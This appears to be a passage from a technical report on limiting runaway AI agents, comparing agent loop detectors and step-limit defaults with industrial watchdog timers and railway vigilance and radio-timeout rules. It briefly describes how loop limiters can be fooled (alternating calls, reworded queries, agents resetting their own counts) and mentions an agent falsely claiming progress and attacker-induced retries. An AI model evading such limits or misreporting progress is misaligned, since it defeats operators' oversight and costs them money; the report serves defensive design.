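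A loop detector's window size and threshold affect which loops it finds. *loop_detection.go*, a source file from an agent written in Go, examines the last ten steps and reports a loop if any signature appears more than five times. If an agent strictly alternates between two single-call steps, each signature appears exactly five times, so the detector never reports a loop. It also does nothing before the tenth step, even if the first nine were identical.

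*Tool-loop detection*, from the open-source agent OpenClaw, describes a fuller design. OpenClaw keeps the last 30 tool calls and has separate detectors for plain repeats, alternating calls and polling. When comparing the results of shell commands, it ignores the duration, process number, session number and working directory. It keeps the history of each run separate where it can, so an agent that runs on a schedule doesn't start with counts from its previous run. By default, OpenClaw warns after ten repeats and blocks after twenty if the calls are making no progress.

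Polling can trigger even a careful detector. Suppose an agent checks a software build every minute by calling `get_build(812)`. The arguments stay the same, and so does the result, "running". If the build takes 25 minutes, a limiter that blocks after twenty identical results will interrupt a run that was working properly. If the result also includes the percentage complete, it changes as the build progresses, and the limiter isn't triggered. But if the only addition is the time of the check, every result is different even when the build has frozen, and the limiter fails to detect the problem.

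In *Loop prevention in Deep Agents with repeated tool calls*, Jewells describes a limiter that stopped a run when the same call returned the same result. It worked for most agents but stopped others that repeated calls on purpose, to verify something or make incremental updates. A reply recommended a simple cap on the number of calls to each tool, with exemptions for tools that agents normally call repeatedly. Another option is to replace polling with one call that waits for the build to finish and has its own time limit.

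Rewording can also hide a loop from a check that compares hashes. Searches for "EU refund policy", "refund rules in Europe" and "European returns policy" have three different hashes, though an agent may be repeating the same search. An attacker can cause this too: Chen and colleagues describe false errors that induce an agent to keep retrying with different parameters. If all three searches return an empty list, comparing only the results will catch them. A limiter could also measure how similar the queries are in meaning, but this has the same difficulty as AARM's semantic distance. A cap on the number of searches works regardless of wording.

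Normalising more aggressively risks counting legitimate calls as repeats. A limiter that ignored the `page` field would treat an agent reading pages 1 to 20 of a customer list as stuck on the first page.

Chen and colleagues' system divides a task into subtasks and checks in the business's own records, such as its order database, whether each one is complete, instead of judging progress from the calls alone. This works even if the agent falsely claims to be making progress, but someone has to define in advance what counts as completing each subtask.

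### The defaults in current software

Many developers will leave these settings at their defaults. The figures below for LangGraph and OpenClaw come from their own documentation. The default for OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, comes from a copy of its documentation hosted by Tessl. The figure for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, comes from koda-core, a smaller open-source project that copied it.

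| Software | What it counts | Default |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph for Python, version 1.1.4 onwards | Super-steps in a run | 10,007 |
| LangGraph for JavaScript | Super-steps in a run | 25 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Turns in a run, each with one model call | 10 |
| LangChain's tool-call limiter | Tool calls in a run or conversation | No limit |
| Gemini CLI | Consecutive identical calls | 5 |
| koda-core 0.2.9 | Turns of the loop | 200, or 20 in a sub-agent |
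| OpenClaw | Repeated calls without progress | Off |

The two LangGraph defaults differ by a factor of 400. A simple agent can make 12 model calls under the JavaScript limit and about 5,000 under the Python one, according to the arithmetic in the reply to nirgi. LangChain still calls 25 "the LangGraph default ceiling" in one part of its reference documentation. Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates version 1.2.24 of the Python package to November 20, 2026.

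The figure of 10,007 seems unrelated to safety. The default was 10,000 until version 1.1.4, whose release notes, in NewReleases' *pypi langgraph 1.1.4*, mention a fix to "avoid recursion limit default sentinel collision". A sentinel is a value that a program uses as a marker, here probably to show that the developer hasn't set a limit. A developer might well choose 10,000 deliberately, and the program could then mistake that choice for the marker, which is much less likely with 10,007. For the lower figure, LangChain warns only that complex programs may reach the default limit naturally.

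When an agent exceeds the turn limit in OpenAI's SDK, the SDK raises an error or returns an answer the developer has prepared, according to OpenAI's *Running agents*. A later release lets developers turn the limit off, according to NewReleases.

OpenClaw leaves its main detectors off on the grounds that the most capable models rarely need them, but it turns on a narrower check by default. When an agent's record grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, and the agent may then restart the same loop with no trace of having tried it. The check watches the next three calls and ends the run if all three are identical and return identical results.

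When Gemini CLI detects a loop, it first sends the model a message suggesting that it step back, then stops the run if it detects a loop again, according to koda-core's *loop_guard.rs*. According to the same file, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and OpenAI's, Codex, have no loop detection. That claim comes from another project's developers, and either product may have changed since.

A default in the documentation may also differ from the limit in force. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf set a limit of 100 that worked locally, but the deployed version of the same app still stopped at 25. That limit was too strict, but the same fault could leave an operator with one that is far too loose, and only a test on the deployed system would reveal it.

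### Counting across sub-agents

An agent can delegate part of its task to other agents. If each agent has its own limit, the combined total grows with the number of agents. In koda-core, the main loop can run up to 200 times and each sub-agent's loop up to 20 times. If every turn of the main loop started one sub-agent, and every sub-agent used all 20 of its turns, the total would be 200 + 200 × 20 = 4,200 turns.

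Whether a turn limit covers a second agent's turns depends on how the software starts that agent. In OpenAI's SDK, an agent can hand the task to another within the same loop, so both agents' turns count toward the same limit. An agent can also call another as a tool, which starts a nested run. The turn limit applies to a single run, so the outer run's limit doesn't count turns in the nested run.

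The limiter can give each run an identifier and pass it on to every sub-agent, including those started by other sub-agents, so that all their calls add to one count. The limiter has to assign the identifier itself, because an agent that could choose its own could restart the count by picking a new one.

The limiter must check and increase the count in a single operation. Suppose two sub-agents share a cap of 200 calls and have made 199 together. If each requests another call and the limiter checks both requests before recording either, it reads 199 both times and allows both calls, bringing the total to 201. Agents running on several machines need to share the same counter, and the machines should refuse calls if they can't reach it.

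Alternatively, a parent can give each sub-agent part of its own budget. With 100 calls left, it might give 30 to each of two sub-agents and keep 40. The agents then need no shared counter while they work, but one sub-agent may run out while another still has unused calls.

Retries can also give an agent a new allowance if each attempt starts counting from zero. Chen and colleagues give each subtask one token budget, which the agent cannot renew by trying again or changing its plan. If a subtask fails or exhausts its budget, any further attempt must draw on a recovery pool shared by all subtasks, which never refills. Their system also fixes the list of subtasks before the run begins, so an agent cannot get more tokens by adding subtasks.

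It is better to look for repeats within each agent but apply the budget across all of them. Ten sub-agents may each read the same configuration file once, and a shared detector would count ten identical calls. If a parent agent keeps assigning the same failed job to new sub-agents, the repetition will appear in the parent's own calls.

### The parts of a testable clause

"The agent shall not make excessive calls" gives an inspector nothing to test. "At most ten calls a minute" is better, but the fixed window above satisfies one reading of it while allowing 20 calls in 20 seconds. A testable clause has to settle seven points, shown here for the payments agent:

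| Part | What the clause states | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Requests for `draft_payment`, including refused and failed ones | Include some requests that will fail |
| Scope | One run, including all its sub-agents | Split the requests between the agent and a sub-agent |
| Window | Any period of 60 seconds | Send some requests just before a new minute and the rest just after |
| Clock | The limiter's own timer, which ignores changes to the time of day | Move the computer's clock forward by an hour during the test |
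| Reset rule | A request leaves the count after 60 seconds; only a new run clears the count sooner | Send the agent a new message halfway through |
| Threshold | Ten requests allowed; the eleventh causes a trip | Send exactly ten, then one more |
| Action | The limiter refuses the eleventh request and ends the run | Check that the eleventh request never reached the payments system |

The rule for when a count resets is easy to leave out. LangChain counts the tool calls in a run from the last message sent by a person. If another program drives the agent and sends "continue" as though a person had typed it, each message resets the count. LangChain also offers a count that lasts for the whole conversation, and its *ModelCallLimitMiddleware* offers both options for model calls.

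A clause about identical calls must also list the fields that the limiter ignores when it compares arguments and results. Otherwise, two inspectors could send the same twenty requests and disagree about whether the agent repeated itself.

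## How do watchdog timers work in industrial control?

An industrial controller is a small computer that reads sensors and operates equipment such as valves, motors and heaters. If its program freezes while a valve is open, the valve stays open. Engineers guard against this with a watchdog timer, which counts up to a set limit, called the timeout, unless a signal from the program resets it to zero.

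*Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits*, a guide from the chip maker Analog Devices, describes the basic cycle. Suppose a program runs ten routines in each pass through its main loop and signals the watchdog at the end of the pass, and the timeout is 100 milliseconds (ms). If the program gets stuck in the fifth routine, it doesn't send the signal. After 100 ms without a signal, the watchdog resets the controller, and the system goes to its safe state, here by closing the valve, so that it can do no further harm.

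### A separate clock

Many controllers have a watchdog on the same chip as the processor. Analog Devices warns against relying on it alone, because a single fault in the chip could disable both (a common-cause failure). IEC 61508, the basic international standard for electronic safety systems, specifies watchdogs with a "separate time base", meaning their own clock.

If the processor and its watchdog share a clock, a fault that slows the clock to half speed affects both. A pass that should take 80 ms takes 160 ms, but the watchdog's 100 ms timeout stretches to 200 ms, so it never trips and the controller reacts late to everything.

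Developers can easily make a similar mistake with an agent. A harness that checks elapsed time only between turns cannot stop a tool call that hangs, because the next check never runs. To enforce a one-hour limit on a run, the operator needs a timer outside the loop that can end the process.

### Early signals and skipped steps

If a fault makes the program skip five of its ten routines, the program finishes its pass early and signals the watchdog as usual. A simple watchdog accepts this signal, but a windowed watchdog also requires a minimum time between signals. If its window opens at 60 ms and closes at 100 ms, a signal after 40 ms causes a reset, just as a missing one does.

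This minimum resembles a rate limit. The accounting agent made a call about every quarter of a second, so a minimum gap of one second would have tripped the watchdog on the second call. The same minimum would also have stopped an agent that was working normally but made two quick calls in a row, which a token bucket would allow.

A windowed watchdog still can't detect routines that run in the wrong order but take the usual time. To catch this, Analog Devices gives each routine its own marker, which the routine writes to a list as it runs. After the last routine, the program signals the watchdog only if the list is complete and in the right order. It must then clear the list, or the old markers could make the next pass look complete.

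One of the company's chips also makes the controller do a calculation. The chip holds a number, and the controller must use a fixed rule to work out the next one and return it within the window. The rule runs through all 255 non-zero values of an eight-bit number in a scrambled order, so a controller that keeps sending the same answer fails. A correct answer shows that the processor can still calculate, but the rest of the program could still be malfunctioning.

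### A program that signals after its work has stopped

The weakness of watchdog timers most relevant to agents is that a program can keep signalling after its real work has stopped. This can happen when programmers send the signal from a timer interrupt, a short routine that the processor runs at fixed intervals whatever else it is doing. The main program can then hang for hours while the interrupt keeps signalling on time.

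| Fault | Simple watchdog | Windowed watchdog | Windowed watchdog with order check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program freezes and its signals stop | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| The program skips routines and signals too early | Misses | Detects | Detects |
| Routines run in the wrong order in the usual time | Misses | Misses | Detects |
| An interrupt keeps signalling while the main program hangs | Misses | Misses | Detects, if the signal depends on the markers |
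| Every routine runs correctly, but a sensor reading has frozen | Misses | Misses | Misses |

The last row remains a problem because markers show only that each routine ran. If a temperature reading is stuck at 60 degrees, the controller can read it, calculate a response and adjust the heater, all in the right order and on time, while the tank boils.

A looping agent is in a similar condition. Its harness works, the model produces requests, and the tools return results. A watchdog that required a signal on every turn would have received several a second from the accounting agent. A check on the order of steps would also have passed, since each turn ran the same steps in the same order.

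The designer therefore has to tie the signal to evidence of progress. For the accounting agent, the limiter could reset the timer only when the ledger shows another reconciled entry. Chen and colleagues' checks on business records could supply such signals. The timeout then limits how long the agent may go without progress, however busy it is.

### Diagnostic coverage

IEC 61508 grades watchdogs by diagnostic coverage, which is the proportion of dangerous failures that a check detects. If dangerous failures occur at a rate λ_D and the check detects those that occur at a rate λ_DD, then

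coverage = λ_DD / λ_D

Part 7 of the standard describes the techniques, and Part 2 assigns the grades. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), the Indian edition of an older Part 7, lists five techniques for monitoring a program's sequence. Analog Devices reports the grades for three of them. Engineers conventionally read the grades "low", "medium" and "high" as 60%, 90% and 99%.

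| Technique | Highest coverage a maker can claim | Dangerous failures missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Watchdog with a separate clock and no window | Low (60%) | 400 |
| Watchdog with a separate clock and a window | Medium (90%) | 100 |
| Combined checks on timing and order | High (99%) | 10 |

These grades are maximums, so fitting a windowed watchdog doesn't guarantee 90%. Analog Devices notes that only fault insertion can validate the claim for a design that differs from those in the standard, as the calculating watchdog does. In this test, engineers deliberately cause faults and record how many the watchdog detects.

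The grades also apply to hardware failures, such as a damaged memory cell that sends the processor to the wrong instruction. IEC 61508 deals with programming mistakes mainly through requirements on how a company develops and checks its software. So the 99% figure does not measure how many stuck agents a loop detector would catch. IEC (2010) cautions that the references in Part 7 may not represent the state of the art.

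### Safety integrity levels and certification

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for how reliably a safety function must work. For a function in frequent or continuous use, the probability of a dangerous failure per hour must be below 10⁻⁵ for SIL 1, 10⁻⁶ for SIL 2, 10⁻⁷ for SIL 3 and 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4. A rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour is about one failure in 1,100 years of operation.

Coverage affects the safety integrity level (SIL) because failures that the watchdog misses remain dangerous. They occur at a rate of λ_D × (1 − coverage), where λ_D is the controller's dangerous failure rate. If a controller has one dangerous failure per million hours, a simple watchdog can reduce the rate to 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at best, a windowed one to 10⁻⁷, and combined checks to 10⁻⁸. Only combined checks bring this controller below the SIL 3 limit, and failures in other parts of the system would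 add to the total.

The level applies to the whole safety function, from the sensor to the valve or motor. PROFIsafe is a protocol for sending safety messages over ordinary industrial networks. The *PROFIsafe System Description* (2016), from the industry association PROFIBUS & PROFINET International, explains how to work out the level. Each device has a claim limit, the highest level it can support. The engineer finds the lowest claim limit in the chain, then adds up the devices' failure rates and checks which level the total meets. The function gets the lower of these two levels.

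Suppose the rates of a sensor, a network, a controller and a motor drive add up to 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That total is low enough for SIL 3, but if the drive's claim limit is SIL 2, the function reaches only SIL 2.

The IEC leaves product certification to independent bodies, such as Germany's TÜV organisations (*Industrial communication networks*, 2024). For PROFIsafe devices, accredited laboratories test the protocol, and assessment bodies judge the whole device against IEC 61508. An assessor of a watchdog function would typically examine the maker's development process, check the failure calculations, and review fault tests, which might include stopping the controller's clock or sending a signal too early. The maker must also supply a safety manual that states the device's claim limit and failure rate.

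PROFIBUS & PROFINET International could derive its protocol tests systematically, including cases a device should accept and cases it should reject, because the protocol is a finite state machine, with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. A limiter's counters and timers can also be a finite state machine, even though the model they restrict is not.

The IEC notes that adding a safety protocol to an ordinary device doesn't make it a safety device. By the same reasoning, using a certified timer to stop an agent would not make the agent certified.

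A watchdog can also fail unnoticed, because a failed timer looks the same as one that has had no reason to trip. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* points out that industrial safety systems may run for 20 or 30 years without being switched off, so engineers can't rely on start-up tests. For machinery, European recommendations call for a diagnostic test at least once a year at SIL 2 and once a month at SIL 3.

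### The two bounds on a timeout

A watchdog timeout must be long enough for normal work to finish but short enough to prevent harm. How short depends on the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from the equipment users' association EEMUA, defines this as the time between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function doesn't act.

Let *C* be the longest legitimate time between two signals, *T* the timeout, *R* the time needed to reach the safe state, and *P* the process safety time. A program that is working properly must never reach the timeout, so *T* > *C*. If the program freezes immediately after a signal, the watchdog takes the full *T* to detect it, and the equipment then needs *R* to respond. IEC 61508 requires detection and response together to take less than the process safety time, so *T* + *R* < *P*. Combining the two gives

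*C* < *T* < *P* − *R*

In one example, a tank overflows 2,000 ms after its controller freezes with the valve open. The valve takes 1,250 ms to close, and the longest legitimate pass through the program takes 180 ms, so the watchdog's timeout must lie between 180 and 750 ms.

If the timer can run 10% fast or slow, the range narrows. The shortest actual timeout, 0.9 × *T*, must exceed 180 ms, so *T* must be above 200 ms. The longest, 1.1 × *T*, must stay below 750 ms, so *T* must be below about 680 ms. An engineer might choose 300 ms. In the worst case the watchdog then trips after 330 ms and the valve closes at 1,580 ms, which leaves 420 ms to spare.

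With a slower valve that takes 1,850 ms to close, the timeout would have to be both above 180 ms and below 150 ms, which is impossible. The engineer would have to change the system, for example by using a faster valve, a shorter program or a larger tank.

The program's worst-case execution time is the time its longest pass takes. Engineers can calculate it by finding the slowest path through the code, which requires a known maximum number of iterations for every loop. They can also time many passes and add a margin, but the tests may never trigger the slowest path. Part 7 of IEC 61508 lists limited use of recursion and interrupts among its coding techniques, and both restrictions make the slowest path easier to find.

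Engineers avoid the halting problem by writing programs whose loops have fixed limits, but an agent's loop has a limit only if the operator sets one.

The process safety time can be hard to establish even in a factory. A member of the committee for IEC 61511, the process-plant standard, said in a podcast from the consultancy Kenexis (2025) that engineers often misuse the term and that its definition is only partly helpful. The committee has created an additional term.

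Part of the confusion is about when to start counting the response time. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining magazine PTQ, separates the time before a measurement reaches its trip point from the time left afterwards. If pressure takes ten minutes to reach a vessel's limit, and seven of those pass before the trip point, the safety system has only three minutes to respond.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that spends money. The accounting agent spent about $14 a second, so an operator willing to lose $500 would have had a process safety time of about 36 seconds. If stopping the agent takes 6 seconds, a timeout on progress must be below 30 seconds. If reconciling an entry sometimes legitimately takes two minutes, no timeout can be long enough to let that work finish and short enough to keep the loss within $500.

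A rate limit of one call every ten seconds would lengthen the 36 seconds to about 25 minutes. It would also slow legitimate runs, so the operator would have to recalculate both bounds.

### Response time across a safety network

In a larger plant, a safety signal passes through several devices, each with its own delay and watchdog. A common source of such a signal is a light curtain, a set of beams in front of a press. If a worker's hand breaks a beam, the press must stop before the hand reaches it.

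The network can also make a failed program appear to be running, because some switches store messages and could deliver an old one repeatedly. PROFIsafe numbers its messages in sequence, and the receiver's watchdog restarts only when the message with the next number arrives. An agent's heartbeat could include a similar counter, though it would show only that the signal was new.

IEC 61784-3, the general standard for safety networks, covers the response time of a safety function. For PROFIsafe, one of its profiles, PROFIBUS & PROFINET International gives this formula:

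response time = sum of worst-case delays + largest (watchdog time − worst-case delay)

The sum covers the case where a signal takes the maximum time at every stage. The extra term covers the case where a stage fails just as the signal reaches it, since the failure may go undetected until that stage's watchdog expires. The formula adds only the largest excess because it assumes that only one part fails at a time.

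ABB's *Safety function response time*, from the manual for one of the company's safety controllers, provides figures for a small system:

| Stage | Worst-case delay (ms) | Watchdog time (ms) | Excess (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input module | 14.5 | 14.5 | 0 |
| Transfer to the controller | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Controller | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Transfer to the output module | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Output module | 8 | 8 | 0 |
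| **Total or largest value** | **48.5** | | **10** |

The response time is 48.5 + 10 = 58.5 ms. For this calculation, ABB counts half of each transfer's watchdog time as the delay and the other half as the excess, instead of measuring the transfer delays separately.

Designers calculate the minimum distance between the press and a light curtain that can detect a finger by multiplying the response time by a hand speed of 2 metres a second. ABB's 58.5 ms gives 11.7 cm. The full calculation also includes the curtain's own delay and the time the press takes to stop, as Schneider Electric's *Safety Response Time for SLCv2* shows for another system. If those add 200 ms, the total is 258.5 ms and the curtain must be at least 51.7 cm from the press.

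Longer timeouts increase this distance. In a second ABB example, the signal also crosses a factory network, and each transfer has a watchdog time of 30 ms instead of 20 ms. The calculated response time rises from 58.5 to 73.5 ms, which adds 3 cm to the distance.

Tolerating lost messages also lengthens the response time. In Schneider Electric's formula for a symmetrical system, each additional lost packet tolerated adds two message periods. With a period of 20 ms, that adds 40 ms, during which a hand moves 8 cm. A limiter that allows an agent several failed attempts before it trips likewise has to count the time and money spent on those attempts.

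The PROFINET forum post *Why Should the Watchdog Time (F_WD_Time) Not Be More Than 130%* (PS-cE, 2024) quotes a recommendation that the watchdog time exceed the summed delays by no more than 30%. Beyond that limit, according to the post, the model behind the formula needs changes to remain valid.

Timeouts that are too short cause false trips. The OPC Foundation, which publishes an industrial protocol, sets the minimum at the sum of four worst-case delays: the request, the sender's processing, the reply and the receiver's processing. If these are 8, 10, 8 and 10 ms, the timeout must be at least 36 ms. The protocol then adds at most the timeout plus one receiver cycle to the response time, or 46 ms if a cycle takes 10 ms.

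False trips can also lead to danger. PROFIBUS & PROFINET International warns that they may tempt production staff to tamper with or remove a safety function. An operator who keeps losing legitimate agent runs to false trips is similarly tempted to switch off the limiter.

### The scan-cycle watchdog

Factories often use programmable logic controllers (PLCs), which repeat a short cycle called a scan. In each scan, the PLC reads its inputs, runs its program and updates its outputs. A scan-cycle watchdog stops the controller if one scan takes too long.

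Scan times vary because the PLC doesn't do the same amount of work in each scan. For example, an alarm may trigger code that normally doesn't run. ABB says the right watchdog value depends on the number of safety devices, the program and the system's configuration.

In ABB's method, the engineer runs the application in a test, reads the longest scan time the controller recorded, and sets the watchdog about 30% higher to prevent unnecessary stops. If the longest scan took 1.5 ms, the result is 1.95 ms, which the engineer might round up to 2 ms.

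ABB counts the controller's delay as three times the scan watchdog time, so a 2 ms scan watchdog gives the 6 ms in the table. ABB also requires each transfer's watchdog time to be at least twice the scan watchdog time, because otherwise a slow but valid scan could stop the system. Here that minimum is 4 ms, well below the 20 ms in the example.

The engineer still has to check the response time against the hazard. PLCnext's *Safety Function Response Time (SFRT)*, which covers another family of controllers, requires engineers to determine a maximum response time for each safety function and stay within it. If a watchdog set to the longest scan plus 30% makes the response too slow, the engineer has to shorten the program or move the curtain, because the watchdog can't be set any lower.

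The 30% margin is reliable only if the test comes close to the longest scan the plant will produce. If the longest scan occurs when twenty alarms arrive together and the test included only two, a false trip could stop the plant during an emergency. Engineers can connect every device and trigger the alarms together before choosing the timeout. An agent's developer can also test long tasks and slow tools, but a user may later assign a task ten times as long as any in the test.

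## How do railways limit silence, delay and repetition?

A train driver can fall asleep or collapse at the controls while the train continues at full speed. European trains therefore have a watchdog that monitors the driver, and many also monitor the radio messages that tell them how far and how fast they may go. Each function acts when its time limit expires. European rules specify how both functions work but largely let train operators and national authorities choose the length of the time limits.

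### The driver's activity control

The requirement is in clause 4.2.9.3.1 of Regulation 1302/2014, the EU's technical specification for locomotives and passenger trains. In the consolidated text of 27 April 2025 on EUR-Lex (2025), the EU's database of law, the function works as follows while the train is moving:

1. The equipment monitors the driver's actions on recognised controls. These can be a dedicated pedal, button or touch sensor, or ordinary driving controls connected to the train's control system.
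2. If the driver does nothing for *X* seconds, the equipment registers a lack of activity. A workshop can set *X* anywhere from 5 to 60 seconds.
3. If the driver holds one action continuously, it stops counting as activity after a set time of at most 60 seconds.
4. Before registering a lack of activity, the equipment warns the driver, who can still respond and reset it.
5. If the driver doesn't respond, the train applies its full service brake or its emergency brake, since stopping is usually safe for a train. If the service brake fails to apply, the emergency brake follows.

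The range for *X* is wide. At 160 km/h, a train travels about 222 metres in 5 seconds and 2.7 km in 60 seconds. A shorter limit reduces that distance but interrupts the driver more often.

*System Analysis on Driver Monitoring System for Mainline Railway* (Mok, 2024) describes the British device, which waits 60 seconds and then gives the driver 5 seconds to react. At 160 km/h, the train covers 2.9 km in those 65 seconds. Mok considers the delay far too long, and notes that drivers' alertness and attention are a factor in nearly half of cases where a train passes a signal at danger.

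### A sign of life has to change

The rule about held actions covers cases where a pedal stays pressed because the driver has collapsed onto it or someone has placed a toolbox on it. A toolbox can't operate the most common German device, which requires the driver to hold a pedal down and release it briefly every 30 seconds, according to *Safety drive circuit* on the hobby site Eisenbahnfreunde Berlin.

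Even a changing input is weak evidence that a driver is alert. Mok reports that drivers can trick or isolate the British device, and that resetting it can become a habit. A driver may then press the pedal without watching the signals. A small motor that lifted the toolbox every 20 seconds would also satisfy the device.

Operating the brake or throttle is better evidence that a driver is attentive than pressing a button with no other purpose, because it is part of the work. But on a long, straight stretch an attentive driver may have no reason to touch either control, so the button is still useful.

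An agent that keeps making the same call and getting the same result is like a train driver holding down one pedal. The accounting agent kept generating new corrections, so it would have passed a test that only checked whether its actions changed.

### Radio silence

The European Train Control System (ETCS) is a common signalling system for European railways. On lines with its Level 2 equipment, a trackside computer called a radio block centre sends each train permission to run to a certain point. The on-board computer keeps the train from passing that point even if the radio fails, so silence isn't immediately dangerous. But during the silence the centre can't withdraw the permission if, for example, there is an obstacle on the track.

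ETCS limits radio silence with a variable called T_NVCONTACT. ERA's *T_NVCONTACT*, from the EU's railway agency, defines it as the longest time a train can go without a safe message from the radio block centre before it reacts. Another variable, M_NVCONTACT, selects the reaction. The ETCS specification allows an emergency stop called a train trip, the service brake, or no reaction.

Both variables are "national values", which the train receives from the trackside. They stay valid until the train receives new ones, often at a national border (ERA, 2023). In Germany, the network company DB Netz (2022) set the time to 40 seconds and chose a forced service brake as the reaction. At 250 km/h, a train covers 2.8 km in 40 seconds.

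DB Netz counts the 40 seconds from the moment the radio block centre creates a message. If the message takes 6 seconds to arrive, 34 remain. If the count started on arrival, a network that delivered every message a minute late would keep resetting the timer, and the train would always run on information at least a minute old. An agent can have the same problem when a tool returns a stored account balance. The limiter should count the balance's age from when the bank produced the figure, even if the result arrived only a second ago.

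### Seven ways a message can go wrong

A message can also arrive on time and still be false or out of date. EN 50159 is the European standard for sending railway safety messages over networks that nobody designed for safety. The 2010 edition, in the version from the Dutch standards body NEN (2010), lists seven threats and the defences that can protect against each:

| Threat | Example | Possible defences |
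|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The network delivers an old "maximum speed 250 km/h" again | Sequence number, time stamp |
| Deletion | An "emergency stop" never arrives | Sequence number |
| Insertion | A message from a third party gets into the exchange | Sequence number, source identifier, feedback message, identification procedure |
| Re-sequencing | Two speed limits arrive in the wrong order | Sequence number, time stamp |
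| Corruption | "30 km/h" becomes "250 km/h" | Safety code, cryptography |
| Delay | An overloaded network holds a message back | Time stamp, timeout |
| Masquerade | An attacker poses as the control centre | Feedback message, identification procedure, cryptography |

A sequence number increases with each message, a time stamp records when the message was sent, and a timeout limits the gap between messages. A safety code is a value calculated from the message's contents, so an altered message no longer matches its code. A feedback message is a reply that the sender can check, and an identification procedure lets the two sides confirm who they are.

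For each threat, the designer must show at least one suitable defence or combination of defences in the safety case, the document that sets out the evidence for a system's safety. Identifiers, a safety code, and either sequence numbers or time stamps are enough on a closed network with a known set of devices. If outsiders could send messages, as on the internet, the designer must add cryptography.

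The defences can also be split between layers of software. According to the research project 4SECURail, one layer in the links between ETCS radio block centres protects against delay, re-sequencing, deletion and repetition, and another protects against corruption, masquerade and insertion.

A new edition of EN 50159 has applied in Estonia since 1 September 2026, according to the country's standards body, EVS (2026). Its January 2025 draft, which iTeh's *EN 50159:2026* (2026) reproduces in part, still covers all seven message errors but leaves the detailed requirements for protecting against outside attackers to cybersecurity standards.

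### One repeated message

Suppose a control centre sends a train one message a second. Each message has a time stamp and a sequence number, which counts from 0 to 255 and then restarts at 0. The train rejects any message more than 40 seconds old.

Message 118, sent at 10:00:00, sets the maximum speed at 250 km/h. At 10:00:50, message 168 lowers it to 80 km/h because of track works. At 10:01:00, a network fault delivers message 118 again. The defences give these results:

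| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Safety code | Passes, because the copy is exact |
| Source identifier | Passes, because the control centre did send the original |
| Sequence number | Fails, because the train expects 178 |
| Time stamp | Fails, because the message is 60 seconds old |

The train discards the copy and keeps to 80 km/h. As in PROFIsafe, the discarded message must not restart the timeout, so the train brakes if only old copies arrive.

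The sequence number would not catch every copy. At 10:04:16, 256 messages after the original, number 118 is due again. If the old copy arrives just before the new message, its number is correct, and only the time stamp shows that it is more than four minutes old. A 32-bit counter would take 136 years to repeat at this rate. EN 50159 doesn't prescribe a counter length, but the safety case has to justify the designer's choice and explain how numbering recovers after an interruption.

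Time stamps require the sender's and receiver's clocks to agree closely enough. The safety case must also cover the delay between producing the information and stamping it, and the delay between checking the stamp and using the information.

EN 50159 does not protect against deliberate or accidental misuse by an authorised source. If a faulty control centre issued the same order ten times, each with a new number and time stamp, the train would accept all ten. A looping agent is an authorised source in this sense. The accounting agent's 15,000 calls were separate requests, and each would have carried a valid number and time stamp.

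Sequence numbers do help with a different fault, duplicate delivery. Suppose an agent requests a payment, the bank makes it, and the network loses the reply. The harness then sends the request again. If both copies have the same request number, the bank can recognise the duplicate and pay only once. A standard for agents therefore needs request numbers to catch duplicate deliveries and loop limits to stop a model that keeps making the same request.

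### One mechanism with different numbers

For the driver's activity control, the train operator chooses a time *X* between 5 and 60 seconds and has to justify the choice. An EU member state may impose a lower maximum on its territory only if it can demonstrate that its existing level of safety depends on that lower limit. Otherwise it can't exclude a train whose operator uses a longer time within the range.

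ETCS on-board software takes its limit on silence from the rail network. It reacts after 40 seconds on DB Netz's lines and switches to another network's values once it receives them. A manufacturer can therefore build and test the mechanism once, over the full range of values, while each authority chooses a limit to suit its own lines.

DB Netz's table also shows a risk of leaving the number open. In "staff responsible" mode, the driver proceeds on their own responsibility, without full supervision by ETCS. ETCS has a maximum distance setting for this mode, but DB Netz set it to infinity, so the limit has no effect. DB Netz does cap the speed, at 40 or 20 km/h depending on the line's equipment.

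The range for *X* rules out such a setting. A clause that requires only "a configurable step limit" for an agent would allow a limit of a billion steps. A better clause would state a permitted range and name who must justify the value chosen within it.

The conditions for releasing the brake can vary as well as the threshold. On DB Netz's Level 2 lines, the train may release the emergency brake as soon as the reason for braking disappears. On lines with a simpler form of ETCS, it must first come to a standstill. If these conditions are also left open, an inspector needs to know how they are set as well as what the threshold is.

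The meaning of a number can also depend on the software version. One of DB Netz's settings caps the braking rate on slippery track at 3.05 metres per second squared. According to a footnote, equipment built to version 3.6.0 or later of the specification treats that entry as a special code meaning that there is no maximum and that the driver's screen should show certain information permanently. LangGraph's developers had a similar problem when their default limit could collide with an internal marker. An operator therefore has to recheck a threshold whenever the limiter's software changes.

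### Who checks the mechanism and the number

Regulation 402/2013 sets out the EU's common safety method, a procedure for assessing the risks of changes to a railway. EUR-Lex's text of the activity-control clause includes a note on how operators must justify *X*, which refers to this method.

Suppose an operator wants to raise *X* from 30 to 45 seconds. The operator first decides whether the change is significant, considering factors such as its novelty, its complexity and the worst result of a failure. If the change isn't significant, the operator records the reasons for that decision. If it is, the operator describes the system and lists the hazards, such as an unconscious driver passing a red signal. At 160 km/h, the extra 15 seconds would let the train run another 667 metres before braking.

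The operator can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk directly. An independent assessment body then examines and reports on how the operator applied the method and whether the results are sound. Finally, the operator declares that the hazards are under control, and remains responsible for them.

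The activity-control clause requires a reliability study, including an estimate of how often the function would fail to detect an inactive driver. The European standard EN 50716 sets requirements for developing and testing the software, and these become stricter at higher integrity levels. It also separates the people who write the software from those who check it, and includes a role for an independent assessor.

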